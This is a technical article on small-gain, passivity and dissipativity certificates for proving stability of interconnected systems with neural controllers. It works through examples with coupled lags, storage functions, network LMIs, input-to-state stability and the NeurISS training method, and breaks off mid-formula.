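# Small-gain, passivity and dissipativity certificates for interconnected neural controllers

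## Why controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together

Small-gain, passivity and dissipativity certificates are mathematical proofs that a system made of several parts will settle down instead of oscillating or running away. Each proof combines a property of every individual part with a condition on how the parts connect. In a small-gain proof, the property is a limit on how strongly the part amplifies a signal. In a passivity proof, it is a limit on the energy the part can give out. Dissipativity is a more general property that includes both. Such proofs are attractive when neural networks do some of the controlling, and when the parts of a power grid or a truck convoy come from makers who keep their designs private. It is harder to tell whether the proofs can still hold in those conditions, and the answer depends on what one part's owner can know about the others.

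### Feedback, equilibrium and stability

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems that each influence the other. For example, a thermostat switches a heater according to the room's temperature, and the heater changes that temperature. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Control is the deliberate use of feedback. A sensor measures, an algorithm computes a correction and an actuator applies it. The loop can correct errors whose causes nobody has modelled, but it can also create instability, which FBSwiki lists as a drawback. For example, a microphone and a loudspeaker that each work properly can howl when one is pointed at the other.

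The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what it does next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves unless something disturbs it. It is stable if the system stays as close to it as we like whenever it starts close enough, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it over time. Many systems return only from nearby states. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns. Asymptotic stability is global if this region contains every state, and local otherwise.

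Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics* (2024), give the one-variable example dx/dt = −x + x³. Near zero, the cubic term is negligible and x decays. When |x| exceeds 1, the cubic term is larger than the linear term and |x| grows without limit. The region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1.

For most systems nobody can solve the equations and read off the answer in this way. A Lyapunov function makes the solution unnecessary. It is a function V of the state that is lowest at the equilibrium and falls along every trajectory, and if such a function exists the system has nowhere to go but the equilibrium. Tedrake introduces the idea with the energy of a damped pendulum of mass m, length l and damping b:

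E = ½·m·l²·(dθ/dt)² − m·g·l·cos θ,  dE/dt = −b·(dθ/dt)²

The pendulum's energy never rises. The loss of energy pauses at the top of each swing, where the speed is zero, but the pendulum cannot stay there unless it is at an equilibrium, so it must end up at rest. In general, for dx/dt = f(x) with the equilibrium at zero, the conditions are V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)·f(x) < 0 everywhere else. If they hold only in some region, then any bounded set {x : V(x) ≤ c} inside it belongs to the region of attraction. For the cubic example, V = ½x² gives dV/dt = −x² + x⁴, which is negative exactly when 0 < |x| < 1.

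Stability is easy to check for a linear system dx/dt = A·x, where A is a matrix. Every solution is a combination of terms that grow or shrink at rates set by the eigenvalues of A, so the system is globally stable exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. A computer can then always find a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx by taking any positive definite matrix Q and solving PA + AᵀP = −Q for P.

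### Two lags

Take two copies of about the simplest stable system there is, a first-order lag:

dx/dt = −x + k·u,  y = x

Here u is the input, y is the output and k is a positive constant. Under a constant input, the output settles at k times that input, so k measures how strongly the lag responds. Without input, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x, which does not contain k, and the state decays as e^(−t). Each lag alone is therefore equally stable for every k.

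Now let each lag drive the other, with u1 = x2 and u2 = x1:

dx1/dt = −x1 + k·x2,  dx2/dt = −x2 + k·x1

The eigenvalues are −1 + k and −1 − k. The first comes from adding the two equations, which shows that the sum x1 + x2 changes at a rate of (k − 1) times itself. The sum decays when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1, because each lag then returns more than it receives. With k = 2 and both states starting at 0.01, each state exceeds 200 after ten time units, whereas the state of either lag alone would have fallen below 10⁻⁶.

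Change one sign, so that u1 = −x2 and u2 = x1. The eigenvalues become −1 ± jk, where j is the square root of −1. Their real part is −1 whatever the value of k, so the pair is stable for every k. A larger k only makes the states circle faster on their way to zero. The function V = ½(x1² + x2²) proves the same thing without eigenvalues:

dV/dt = −x1² − x2² − k·x1·x2 + k·x1·x2 = −2V

The two coupling terms cancel, so the connection adds to one lag only what it takes from the other. With the earlier coupling, the terms have the same sign and add up to 2k·x1·x2, which can outweigh the losses when k is above 1.

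If the size of the coupling, k, is below 1, the pair is stable with either sign, so knowing k is enough to prove stability. If k is above 1, stability depends on the sign. Control engineers usually write the loop with the minus sign included, as u1 = e1 − y2 and u2 = e2 + y1, where e1 and e2 are external signals.

A minus sign in the loop does not always make it stable, however. Three lags connected in a ring, with u1 = −x3, u2 = x1 and u3 = x2, have eigenvalues −1 − k and −1 + k/2 ± j·(√3/2)·k, so the ring is unstable for k above 2. Each lag delays the signal, and after three lags the correction can arrive late enough to increase the deviation instead of reducing it. The minus sign keeps a pair of lags stable at every k because each lag is passive, a property that a chain of two lags lacks.

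### Neural controllers

A neural controller is a neural network that computes the control input u from measurements. The simplest kind, u = φ(x), passes the measured state x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry, often the ReLU function max(0, z). Other neural controllers have internal memory, whose contents are part of the loop's state.

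*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the interest in neural controllers. A large enough network can approximate any continuous control law as closely as desired, and it runs fast on modest hardware, where solving an optimisation problem at every step might take too long. Some neural controllers also come with stability proofs. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a small network holds an iron ball at a set height, and an automated solver confirms that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a given region of a three-variable state space.

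Such proofs are much harder to get than eigenvalues. With a network in the loop, the eigenvalues of the linearised system describe only what happens near the equilibrium, as in the cubic example. A ReLU network follows a linear law (plus a constant) within each flat-sided region of the state space, but there can be a huge number of regions. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, counted 6.4 million for a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons. Showing that the law in each region is stable by itself would not be enough, because switching between stable linear laws can make the whole system unstable. Detailleur and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether a loop is asymptotically stable is in general NP-hard, even if the network has a single neuron. This means no known method answers every such case efficiently, though particular cases may still be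 easy.

A common response is to use a second neural network as the Lyapunov function. Training pushes it to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, but Yarbrough and colleagues point out that it may still violate them between samples. Their program therefore checks every region of the function's domain and sends any violation back for more training. They also proved that this kind of check is co-NP-complete, which means that a given counterexample is quick to confirm but ruling out all counterexamples may take very long.

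The program in *Hyperlyve* took 77 seconds to find and prove a function for a ten-variable epidemic model, but 3,194 seconds for a robot arm with four state variables and a neural controller. Running time clearly depends on the complexity of the controller and the machine as well as on dimension. Still, the paper's stability benchmarks go no higher than ten variables.

### Why one Lyapunov function for the whole is often out of reach

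Two coupled subsystems form one larger system, so one could look for a single Lyapunov function V that depends on every variable. This is trivial for two lags, but for a convoy of a hundred trucks with three state variables each, V has 300 arguments.

Sum-of-squares methods, a standard tool for nonlinear systems, search for a polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares and so is never negative. A fourth-degree polynomial has 1,001 coefficients in ten variables and about 349 million in 300. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023) write in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* that such methods do not scale to networks because of this growth, and that most work on neural certificates had dealt with ten dimensions or fewer. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, also concludes that direct methods, including those that start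 from a complete model, do not scale to networks.

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) trained one Lyapunov function for a ring of subsystems, each with one state variable and each influenced by its neighbour. The function covered 87% of the state space for two subsystems, 30% for four and 0.85% for eight. Much of this fall is geometric, since the largest ball that fits inside a square fills 79% of it, while the largest inside an eight-dimensional cube fills 1.6%. The checking times are better evidence that larger systems are harder to certify. With functions of the same depth, checking on a graphics processor that the Lyapunov function decreases took 13 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart and nine and a half hours for an industrial robot arm.

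In *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems*, Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026) write that full models are computationally intractable for grids full of converters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels, batteries and data centres to the network. The models are also unavailable, they write, because operators and vendors keep their data separate, so faster computers would not solve the problem. Interactions between converters and the grid have caused oscillations in many wind farms.

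A single V for the whole system depends on the behaviour of every part, so a new part or a software update can invalidate the proof. Suppose the two lags have different constants, k1 and k2, and are coupled with plus signs. The eigenvalues are then −1 ± √(k1·k2), so the pair is stable when both constants are 0.5. If the supplier of the second lag ships a more responsive version with k2 = 3, the pair becomes unstable, even though the new version passes every stability test on its own and the first lag has not changed.

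### Proofs from parts

The alternative is a compositional certificate, which proves the whole system stable from one property of each subsystem and a condition on the connections. In the example just given, the properties are the two constants and the condition is k1·k2 < 1. Huang and colleagues trace the approach in power systems to work by Moylan and Hill in the 1970s. Each device needs only a check of its own input-output behaviour, however large the network is, but some stable combinations may fail the condition.

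Zhang and colleagues replaced the single V with one small function per subsystem, each depending only on that subsystem's state, and applied the method to networks of up to 100 subsystems. Adding or replacing subsystems also becomes easier, at least in some networks. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a verified network stays verified when someone adds a separately checked part and correctly accounts for the couplings. Its example is a line of vehicles in which each follower reacts only to the vehicle directly ahead. This is a favourable case because influence runs only one way down the line, without the kind of loop that made the two lags unstable.

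How much an engineer can prove about a loop depends on what they know about the counterpart, the system connected to their own subsystem. Suppose the engineer's subsystem is a lag with k1 = 2 and someone else supplies the counterpart.

An engineer who has a full model of the counterpart can analyse the joint system directly. For example, if the counterpart is a lag with k2 = 0.4 and the signs are positive, the joint system's eigenvalues are about −0.11 and −1.89, so the pair is stable. If the counterpart is large and nonlinear, the engineer still has all the information needed, but the analysis may require too much computation.

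The engineer may instead have only an input-output property that the supplier has promised or someone has measured. For example, the counterpart's output, measured over the whole signal, may never be more than 0.4 times as large as its input. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) call a system with such a constant bound finite gain stable. A signal that travels once round the loop comes back at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times as large, and repeated trips shrink it towards zero. This holds with or without a minus sign in the loop, and whether the counterpart is a lag or a network with a million weights. However, the engineer loses precision. A lag with k2 = 5 would also be safe if the loop contained a minus sign, but the bound of 5 alone cannot show this. The bound's reliability also depends on its source, since a supplier can break a promise and a measurement covers only the inputs tried.

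Finally, the engineer may know nothing about the counterpart, or only that it is stable alone, which is hardly better. For any positive k1, however small, a lag with k2 above 1/k1 is stable alone but makes the pair unstable when the signs are positive. If the loop has a minus sign, a counterpart made of two strong lags in series also makes it unstable, as in the ring of three. The engineer cannot rule out these cases by designing their own subsystem carefully, unless it ignores its input altogether. The engineer starts in this position when the counterpart is opaque, meaning that its inputs and outputs can be observed but its equations and code are unavailable. To prove anything about the loop, the engineer must first obtain an input-output property for the counterpart or enforce one at the connection.

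## Dissipativity: how local energy inequalities add up to a proof for the whole

Most input-output properties used in compositional certificates are special cases of dissipativity, which Jan Willems introduced in 1972. A dissipative subsystem has something like a store of energy, which never grows faster than energy comes in from outside. When several such subsystems exchange signals, one can add up their stores and check whether the total can rise.

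### Storage and supply

A Lyapunov function falls along every trajectory of a system left to itself. The store of a subsystem inside a loop may rise, because its input can push energy in. Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, presents dissipativity as the natural generalisation of Lyapunov functions to systems with inputs and outputs. For a subsystem dx/dt = f(x,u), y = h(x,u), the definition needs two functions. The supply rate w(u,y) is the rate at which energy, or whatever plays its part, enters from outside. The storage function V(x), which is never negative, is the amount the subsystem holds. The subsystem is dissipative with respect to w if, for every starting state, every input and every interval from t0 to t1,

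V(x(t1)) − V(x(t0)) ≤ ∫ w(u,y) dt

If V is differentiable, this is the same as requiring dV/dt ≤ w(u,y) for every x and u. That inequality involves only f, h, V and w, so checking it does not require solving the equations of motion.

Willems's electrical example has two branches between a pair of terminals. One contains a capacitor C and a resistor R_C, the other an inductor L and a resistor R_L. Let v be the voltage across the terminals, i the current flowing in, v_C the voltage on the capacitor and i_L the current in the inductor. The stored energy is V = ½C·v_C² + ½L·i_L², and it changes at the rate

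dV/dt = v·i − (v − v_C)²/R_C − R_L·i_L²

The first term is the electrical power that enters through the terminals, and the other two are the power lost as heat in the resistors. The circuit is therefore dissipative with supply rate v·i. Short-circuiting the terminals makes v zero, so the supply rate is also zero and V becomes an ordinary Lyapunov function.

V does not have to be physical energy, and it is rarely unique. Van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, describes the smallest possible choice, the available storage. This is the most that anyone could extract from the subsystem, starting at x and using any input for any length of time:

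V_a(x) = sup ( −∫ w(u,y) dt )

A subsystem is dissipative exactly when this quantity is finite for every x. This helps when the subsystem's internals are hidden, because the integral contains only inputs and outputs. The proofs below require that some V exists, but the supplier does not have to disclose its formula. However, the supremum is over all inputs, not only those that have been tested.

### Passivity and gain as quadratic supply rates

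The usual supply rates are quadratic, with three matrices Q, S and R:

w(u,y) = yᵀQy + 2yᵀSu + uᵀRu

Setting Q = 0, S = ½I and R = 0 gives w = uᵀy, and a subsystem that is dissipative with this supply rate is passive. The circuit above is an example. A passive subsystem can give back no more energy than it has stored and received.

Setting Q = −I, S = 0 and R = γ²I gives w = γ²|u|² − |y|². Integrating the dissipation inequality and using V ≥ 0 leads to

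∫ |y|² dt ≤ γ² ∫ |u|² dt + V(x(0))

So if the store starts empty, the gain is at most γ, meaning that the output is at most γ times as large as the input, with size measured as the square root of the total squared signal. Q is −I in this case, as in *Equilibrium-Independent Dissipativity with Quadratic Supply Rates* (Simpson-Porco, 2017). Huang and colleagues print Q = I, but the supply rate they write immediately afterwards requires −I.

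For a linear subsystem dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx, we can try V = ½xᵀPx with an unknown positive definite matrix P. Passivity then comes down to two conditions on P:

AᵀP + PA ⪯ 0,  PB = Cᵀ

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a convex condition that a computer can solve efficiently. For the lag dx/dt = −x + k·u, y = x, the second condition reads P·k = 1. The storage function is therefore V = x²/(2k), and

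dV/dt = x·(−x + k·u)/k = u·y − y²/k

The lag is passive for every positive k, with a loss of y²/k to spare. Its gain needs a different storage function, V = x²:

dV/dt = −2x² + 2k·x·u ≤ −2x² + x² + k²u² = k²u² − y²

The gain is at most k. No smaller bound holds, because under a long constant input the output settles at k times the input.

### Adding the inequalities

Suppose two subsystems satisfy dV1/dt ≤ w1(u1,y1) and dV2/dt ≤ w2(u2,y2). Let V = V1 + V2 and add the inequalities. Then substitute the connections, which are u1 = −y2 and u2 = y1 when there are no external signals:

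dV/dt ≤ w1(−y2, y1) + w2(y1, y2)

If the right-hand side is nonpositive for all values of y1 and y2, then V cannot rise. The argument uses no other information about the subsystems.

For two passive subsystems, the right-hand side is −y2·y1 + y1·y2 = 0. With the external signals e1 and e2 included, it is e1·y1 + e2·y2, so the closed loop is itself passive and can serve as a subsystem in a larger interconnection. Van der Schaft's example is a robot that exchanges energy with its controller through the motors and with its surroundings through contact. If the mechanism is passive at both the motors and the contact, and the controller is passive, then the controlled robot is passive at the contact, whatever it touches.

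Gains take one more step, because a plain sum of the storage functions often fails. Give the two subsystems gains γ1 and γ2, and weight the storage functions with positive numbers λ1 and λ2. For V = λ1·V1 + λ2·V2, the substitution gives

dV/dt ≤ (λ2·γ2² − λ1)·|y1|² + (λ1·γ1² − λ2)·|y2|²

Both brackets are negative when the ratio λ2/λ1 lies above γ1² and below 1/γ2². Such a ratio exists exactly when γ1·γ2 < 1, which is the classical small-gain condition. For the engineer's lag with k1 = 2 and a counterpart whose gain is at most 0.4, the ratio must lie between 4 and 6.25. With λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 5, the bound is −0.2·|y1|² − |y2|². Equal weights would leave a positive term, 3·|y2|².

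### The two lags again

Passivity proves that two lags of gain k in a negative feedback loop are stable for every k. Their storage functions add up to (x1² + x2²)/(2k), which is the loop's Lyapunov function ½(x1² + x2²) divided by k. The small-gain condition, k·k < 1, proves stability only for k below 1, because the gain supply rate squares the inputs and outputs and so does not depend on the sign of the connection.

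If the lags have different constants k1 and k2, the passivity proof still works, with x1²/(2k1) + x2²/(2k2) as the storage function. Neither supplier has to know the other's constant. The small-gain condition, however, involves the product k1·k2, so the suppliers must exchange their constants or agree on a limit in advance.

When the signs are plus, so that u1 = y2 and u2 = y1, small gain does better because k = 1 is the true limit. The two passivity supply rates add up to 2·y1·y2, which can be positive, so plain passivity gives no certificate for any k. Neither test is stronger than the other, even though a change of variables called the scattering transformation turns passivity into a gain of at most 1.

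A sharper supply rate covers both signs of feedback. The lag satisfies dV/dt = u·y − y²/k, but the plain passivity test drops the last term. If we keep it, the sum for the plus-sign loop is 2·y1·y2 − (y1² + y2²)/k, which is negative away from zero exactly when k is below 1. Engineers record such margins as passivity indices. The choice of supply rate therefore determines which stable loops a compositional proof can certify.

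### Networks

For N subsystems, collect the inputs and outputs in vectors u and y and describe the connections by a matrix M, with u = M·y. The requirement is that positive weights exist for which

λ1·w1(u1,y1) + … + λN·wN(uN,yN) ≤ 0 whenever u = M·y

If each subsystem has one input and one output, put the weights in a diagonal matrix Λ and the coefficients of the supply rates in diagonal matrices Q, S and R. The requirement becomes

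MᵀΛRM + ΛSM + MᵀSΛ + ΛQ ⪯ 0

This is an LMI in the weights. Its size depends on the number of signals the subsystems exchange, so a subsystem with a thousand internal states makes it no larger than a first-order lag would.

The condition goes back to Moylan and Hill's work on large systems. *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems*, which deals with networks of biochemical reactions, uses a version that accounts for the signs of the connections. For the ring of three lags, this proves stability over a wider range of k than small gain does. The ring has u1 = −y3, u2 = y1 and u3 = y2, and each lag has the supply rate u·y − y²/k. With equal weights, the matrix is ½(M + Mᵀ) − (1/k)·I. The largest eigenvalue of ½(M + Mᵀ) is ½, so the matrix is negative definite when k is below 2, which is exactly the range in which the ring is stable. Small gain would require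 k³ < 1.

Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, use an algorithm to choose the supply rates as well as combine them. A central optimization problem, which contains only M and the current supply rates, produces a candidate supply rate for each subsystem. A separate solver for each subsystem then finds the nearest supply rate that it can prove the subsystem satisfies. These two steps repeat until the network condition holds. Each solver needs a model of only its own subsystem, so companies could in principle take part without sharing their designs, though the central party would have to trust the supply rates they return.

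However, the matrix condition requires M to be known. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei, 2025) replaces it with a condition that a computer checks on sampled data. The paper assumes that the signals arriving at each subsystem can be measured, and it proves safety, meaning that the network never enters a given set of bad states, rather than stability.

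Meissen and colleagues proved a converse for linear subsystems whose outputs depend only on their states. Under mild assumptions on M, if a sum of quadratic functions, one per subsystem, proves the desired property of the network, then suitable supply rates exist. *On Structured Lyapunov Functions and Dissipativity in Interconnected LTI Systems* (2019) proves a related result for linear networks whose connection graph has no cycles, and describes supply rates under which the network stays stable if it loses a link.

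So the supply rates add no conservatism in these cases, but using a sum of storage functions may. For two linear subsystems of this kind, setting x2 = 0 makes y2 and u1 zero and puts V2 at its minimum, so only V1 contributes to the total's rate of change. If subsystem 1 is unstable by itself, every positive definite quadratic V1 increases for some x1. A sum of such functions therefore cannot certify a loop in which one subsystem stabilizes another that is unstable by itself.

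Sums can also fail for subsystems that are stable alone. Repášová and van Waarde (2026), in *A Generalized Stability Theorem for Interconnections of Dissipative Behaviors*, study linear subsystems with supply rate u·(dy/dt), which control theorists call negative imaginary. If u is a force and y a position, this supply rate is mechanical power. With plus signs in the loop, the two supply rates add up to

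y2·(dy1/dt) + y1·(dy2/dt) = d(y1·y2)/dt

This can have either sign, and no choice of weights helps in general. But it is the derivative of y1·y2, so moving it to the other side shows that V1 + V2 − y1·y2 cannot rise. For two lags with V = x²/(2k), this function is positive away from zero exactly when k is below 1, which again matches the true limit. Repášová and van Waarde used the same construction to prove the stability of a lag connected to a fourth-order subsystem. The construction is somewhat less modular than a plain sum of storage functions, which is non-negative whenever each function is, because both storage functions must be compared with the product y1·y2.

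### When dissipativity is not yet stability

Even if the total stored energy cannot rise, it may stay constant, so the state need not converge. For example, two integrators, dx/dt = u with y = x, are each passive with V = ½x². Connected in negative feedback, they give dx1/dt = −x2 and dx2/dt = x1, and the state circles forever at constant total energy, like a mass on a spring without friction. For linear systems, Repášová and van Waarde show that the loop is asymptotically stable if the weighted supply rates add up to at most zero and one of the two subsystems satisfies its dissipation inequality strictly.

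A storage function also may not depend on the whole state. For example, if a lag with k = 1 has an extra state variable z that follows dz/dt = z and affects nothing else, the subsystem is still passive with V = ½x², yet z grows without limit from any nonzero starting value. The standard remedy is to assume zero-state detectability, which means that the state converges to zero whenever the input and output both stay at zero. Van der Schaft adds two conditions, that V is zero only at the equilibrium and that the supply rate is negative whenever the input is zero and the output is not. Together, these three assumptions make the subsystem asymptotically stable when it has no input. The gain supply rate meets the supply-rate condition, but plain passivity does not, because u·y is zero whenever u is.

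The same reasoning works for a loop that satisfies the small-gain condition. In such a loop, dV/dt is at most a negative multiple of |y1|² + |y2|², so bounded trajectories must approach motions on which both outputs are zero. Each input is the other subsystem's output up to a sign, so both inputs are also zero on these motions, and detectability then implies that the states converge to equilibrium.

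Detectability is hard to verify when the counterpart is opaque. In the example with z, no measurement of inputs and outputs could reveal that z exists. The buyer can still draw conclusions about the signals that cross the interface, but must rely on the supplier's word for what happens inside.

The corresponding distinction in the network condition is between definite and semidefinite matrices. The usual criterion requires a definite matrix, but Moylan (1981), in *A relaxed dissipativeness test for the stability of large-scale systems*, showed that one can sometimes deduce stability from a semidefinite matrix. The extreme case is two merely passive subsystems, whose matrix is zero.

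### Unknown operating points

The definitions so far measure u, x and y from an equilibrium at zero. Real loops usually settle somewhere else, and the place depends on every part. With a constant external signal e1 and the minus sign, the first of two lags settles at

x1 = k1·e1/(1 + k1·k2)

The designer of the first lag cannot calculate this without k2. That doesn't matter if the subsystems are linear, because deviations from any equilibrium obey the same equations as deviations from zero, but the proof may not carry over if they are nonlinear.

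For example, connect a lag with k = 10 to a memoryless counterpart y2 = u2/(1 + u2²). The counterpart is passive, since u2·y2 is never negative. Without external signals, zero is the only equilibrium and the loop returns to it. Now apply a constant e1 = 0.6. The equilibrium equation becomes

x + 10x/(1 + x²) = 6

which has the solutions 1, 2 and 3. The equilibrium at 2 is unstable, because the counterpart's output falls there as its input rises, and the lag amplifies the effect. The loop ends up at 1 or at 3, depending on where it starts. Both parts passed the passivity test, but only for deviations from zero.

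Equilibrium-independent dissipativity closes this gap. Hines, Packard and Arcak (2011), in *Equilibrium-independent passivity*, introduced the passive form, and Simpson-Porco develops the general theory for quadratic supply rates. For every equilibrium x̄ that some constant input ū can hold, with output ȳ, there must be a storage function that is zero at x̄ and satisfies

dV/dt ≤ w(u − ū, y − ȳ)

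The same w must apply at every equilibrium, although the storage function may differ. Any two equilibria must therefore satisfy w ≥ 0 when compared. For a passive system with one input and one output, this means the steady output never falls as the steady input rises. The counterpart in the example fails this condition as soon as its input exceeds 1.

Moving the old storage function to the new equilibrium is not always enough. Simpson-Porco's example is a mass with position x1 and velocity x2, on a nonlinear spring with convex energy U(x1). The input is a force and the output is the velocity. Around zero, V = ½x2² + U(x1) − U(0) gives dV/dt = u·y − y². A constant force ū shifts the equilibrium to x̄1, but subtracting a constant from V still leaves u·y in the bound where (u − ū)·y should be. One has to subtract the tangent of U as well:

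V = ½x2² + U(x1) − U(x̄1) − U′(x̄1)·(x1 − x̄1)

This is never negative because U is convex, and since U′(x̄1) = ū, the extra term supplies exactly the missing −ū·y.

Incremental dissipativity is even stricter than equilibrium-independent dissipativity, because the inequality must hold between any two trajectories, not only between a trajectory and an equilibrium. Under suitable technical conditions, all trajectories then converge to one another. This is useful for synchronisation, but an engineer does not need it to show that a loop settles. The two properties are equivalent for memoryless subsystems, including neural controllers of the form u = φ(x). For these controllers, an equilibrium-independent gain of at most γ means that φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ, so the change in output is never more than γ times the change in input.

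Meissen and colleagues keep the same matrix inequality for the network and replace each local property with its equilibrium-independent form. If the network has an equilibrium, the conclusion holds there, and nobody has to calculate where it is. Separate suppliers need this because a new set-point, a disturbance or a replaced part can move the whole network's operating point after each supplier has finished testing.

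## Small-gain conditions and neural Lyapunov functions for networks

A subsystem has a constant gain if a single factor limits how much it amplifies signals of any size. Many nonlinear subsystems have no such factor. In dx/dt = −x + u², for example, doubling a steady input u quadruples the steady-state value of x, so the ratio of state to input grows without limit as the input grows. The state still stays bounded when the input is bounded, and it decays once the input stops. Input-to-state stability (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, describes such subsystems with a gain that is a function instead of a number.

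### Input-to-state stability

A system dx/dt = f(x,u) is ISS if every trajectory satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |u|)

The function β grows with the initial state and shrinks to zero over time. The gain γ is zero at zero and increases with the size of the input. The state therefore stays within γ(max |u|) of the equilibrium once the effect of the initial state has decayed. For the lag dx/dt = −x + k·u, the gain is γ(r) = k·r, and for the subsystem with the squared input, it is γ(r) = r².

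ISS requires more than stability without input. The system dx/dt = −x + u·x returns to zero when u = 0, but a constant input of 2 turns it into dx/dt = x, whose nonzero solutions grow without limit.

An ISS Lyapunov function V proves the property without solving the equations. It must fall whenever the state is large compared with the input:

V(x) ≥ γ(|u|)  ⇒  dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|)

where α is positive away from zero. A system is ISS exactly when it has such a function, as Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2009) explain in *Small gain theorems for large scale systems*, though the γ in this condition may differ from the γ in the trajectory bound. For the lag we can take V = |x| and γ(r) = 1.01·k·r. If V is at least that large, then k·|u| is at most V/1.01 and V falls at a rate of about 0.01·V. The gain can be as close to k as we like, as long as it stays above it.

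### Small gain around a loop

Let γ12 be the gain from subsystem 2 to subsystem 1, and γ21 the gain in the other direction. The nonlinear small-gain condition is

γ12(γ21(r)) < r for every r > 0

If both gains are constants, this says that their product is below one. In general, the condition leaves room for an increasing function σ that lies above γ21 and below the inverse of γ12. The loop then has the Lyapunov function

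V = max{ V1(x1), σ⁻¹(V2(x2)) }

The function σ converts V2 to the scale of V1. The larger of V1 and σ(V2) is also large compared with the input to its subsystem, so it decreases, and V decreases with it.

For example, connect the subsystem with the squared input to a lag:

dx1/dt = −x1 + ½·x2,  dx2/dt = −x2 + x1²

Up to an arbitrarily small margin, the gains are γ12(r) = r/2 and γ21(r) = r². The small-gain condition becomes ½r² < r, which holds for 0 < r < 2. This proves that the loop returns to zero from every state with |x1| < 2 and |x2| < 4. The result cannot extend to a larger rectangle containing the corner (x1, x2) = (2, 4), because that corner is a second equilibrium. No constant gain is valid for all inputs to the second subsystem.

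A network may contain many loops. Consider three lags:

dx1/dt = −x1 + 0.5·x2
dx2/dt = −x2 + 1.2·x1 + 0.3·x3
dx3/dt = −x3 + 2·x1

The loop between 1 and 2 has a gain product of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The loop from 1 through 3 and 2 back to 1 has a gain product of 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3. The gain of 2 does not violate the small-gain condition because the other gains in its loop bring the product below 1.

The two inputs of subsystem 2 add up, so it is not enough for the product of gains around every loop to be below one. That would be enough if each subsystem responded only to its strongest input. For linear gains that add, the spectral radius of the gain matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) must be below one. Here it is about 0.96, so the network passes. If we raise the gain of 1.2 to 1.5, the loop products become 0.75 and 0.3, both still below one, but the spectral radius rises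 to 1.02 and the network is in fact unstable.

The Lyapunov function for the original network is again a maximum of scaled terms:

V = max{ |x1|, |x2|/1.9, |x3|/2.1 }

Suppose the second term is the largest. Then |x2| = 1.9·V, while |x1| is at most V and |x3| is at most 2.1·V. Therefore |x2| changes at a rate of at most −1.9·V + 1.2·V + 0.63·V = −0.07·V, which is negative. The same calculation works for the other two terms.

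The scaling factors 1, 1.9 and 2.1 depend on all the gains in the network, so computing them requires collecting every gain. When the gains are nonlinear, the factors become functions. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* proved stability for networks with nonlinear gains and built a Lyapunov function for linear gains. Dashkovskiy and colleagues then built one for nonlinear gains. Their topological proof shows that suitable scaling functions exist but does not construct them, though they point to a numerical algorithm that can.

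ISS gains, like constant gains, do not depend on the sign of a connection, so small-gain conditions that use them cannot certify loops that are stable only because the feedback is negative.

### What small gain offers a neural network

Small-gain conditions also explain why a neural network might be able to represent the Lyapunov function of a large system. To approximate an arbitrary function of n variables with error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs a number of neurons proportional to ε^(−n/m), where m is the number of times the function can be differentiated. With ε = 0.1 and m = 1, a function of ten variables needs about 10¹⁰ neurons.

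Grüne (2020), in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks*, proved that the network size needed to approximate a Lyapunov function grows only polynomially with the state dimension n if the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one small subsystem. He also showed that a version of the nonlinear small-gain condition guarantees that a Lyapunov function of this form exists. The user needs to know only how large the subsystems can be, since training can find how the system divides into them. Grüne tested the method in up to ten dimensions. His proof does not guarantee that training will find a valid Lyapunov function.

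### NeurISS: one small function per subsystem

Zhang and colleagues fix the division in advance. Their method, NeurISS, trains a controller πi(xi) and a function Vi(xi) for every subsystem i. The central result, Lemma 1, has two conditions. First, Vi must be zero on the set of goal states and grow with the distance from it. Second, there must be a rate αi > 0 and gains χij, with χij(a) < a for every a > 0, such that for all states

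Vi(xi) ≥ max χij(Vj(xj))  ⇒  dVi/dt ≤ −αi·Vi(xi)

where the maximum runs over the neighbours j of subsystem i. If both conditions hold everywhere, the whole network converges to its goal from any starting state.

The proof uses V = max Vi. The subsystem with the largest Vi satisfies the condition on the left-hand side, because every χij reduces its argument. Its Vi therefore decreases, and so does V.

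Scaling the Lyapunov functions removes most of the difference between requiring every gain to be below one and the seemingly weaker condition on loops. In the network of three lags, setting V3 = |x3|/2.1 reduces the gain of 2 to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. NeurISS relies on training for such scales. This is convenient when one team trains all the functions, but difficult for separate suppliers, because a function that suits one set of neighbours may have the wrong scale for another.

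An implication is awkward to train on, because it is either true or false and has no slope for the training algorithm to follow. "A implies B" means that A is false or B is true, so NeurISS penalises both ways of failing:

L_A = ReLU( Vi − max χi(Vj) + ε_A )
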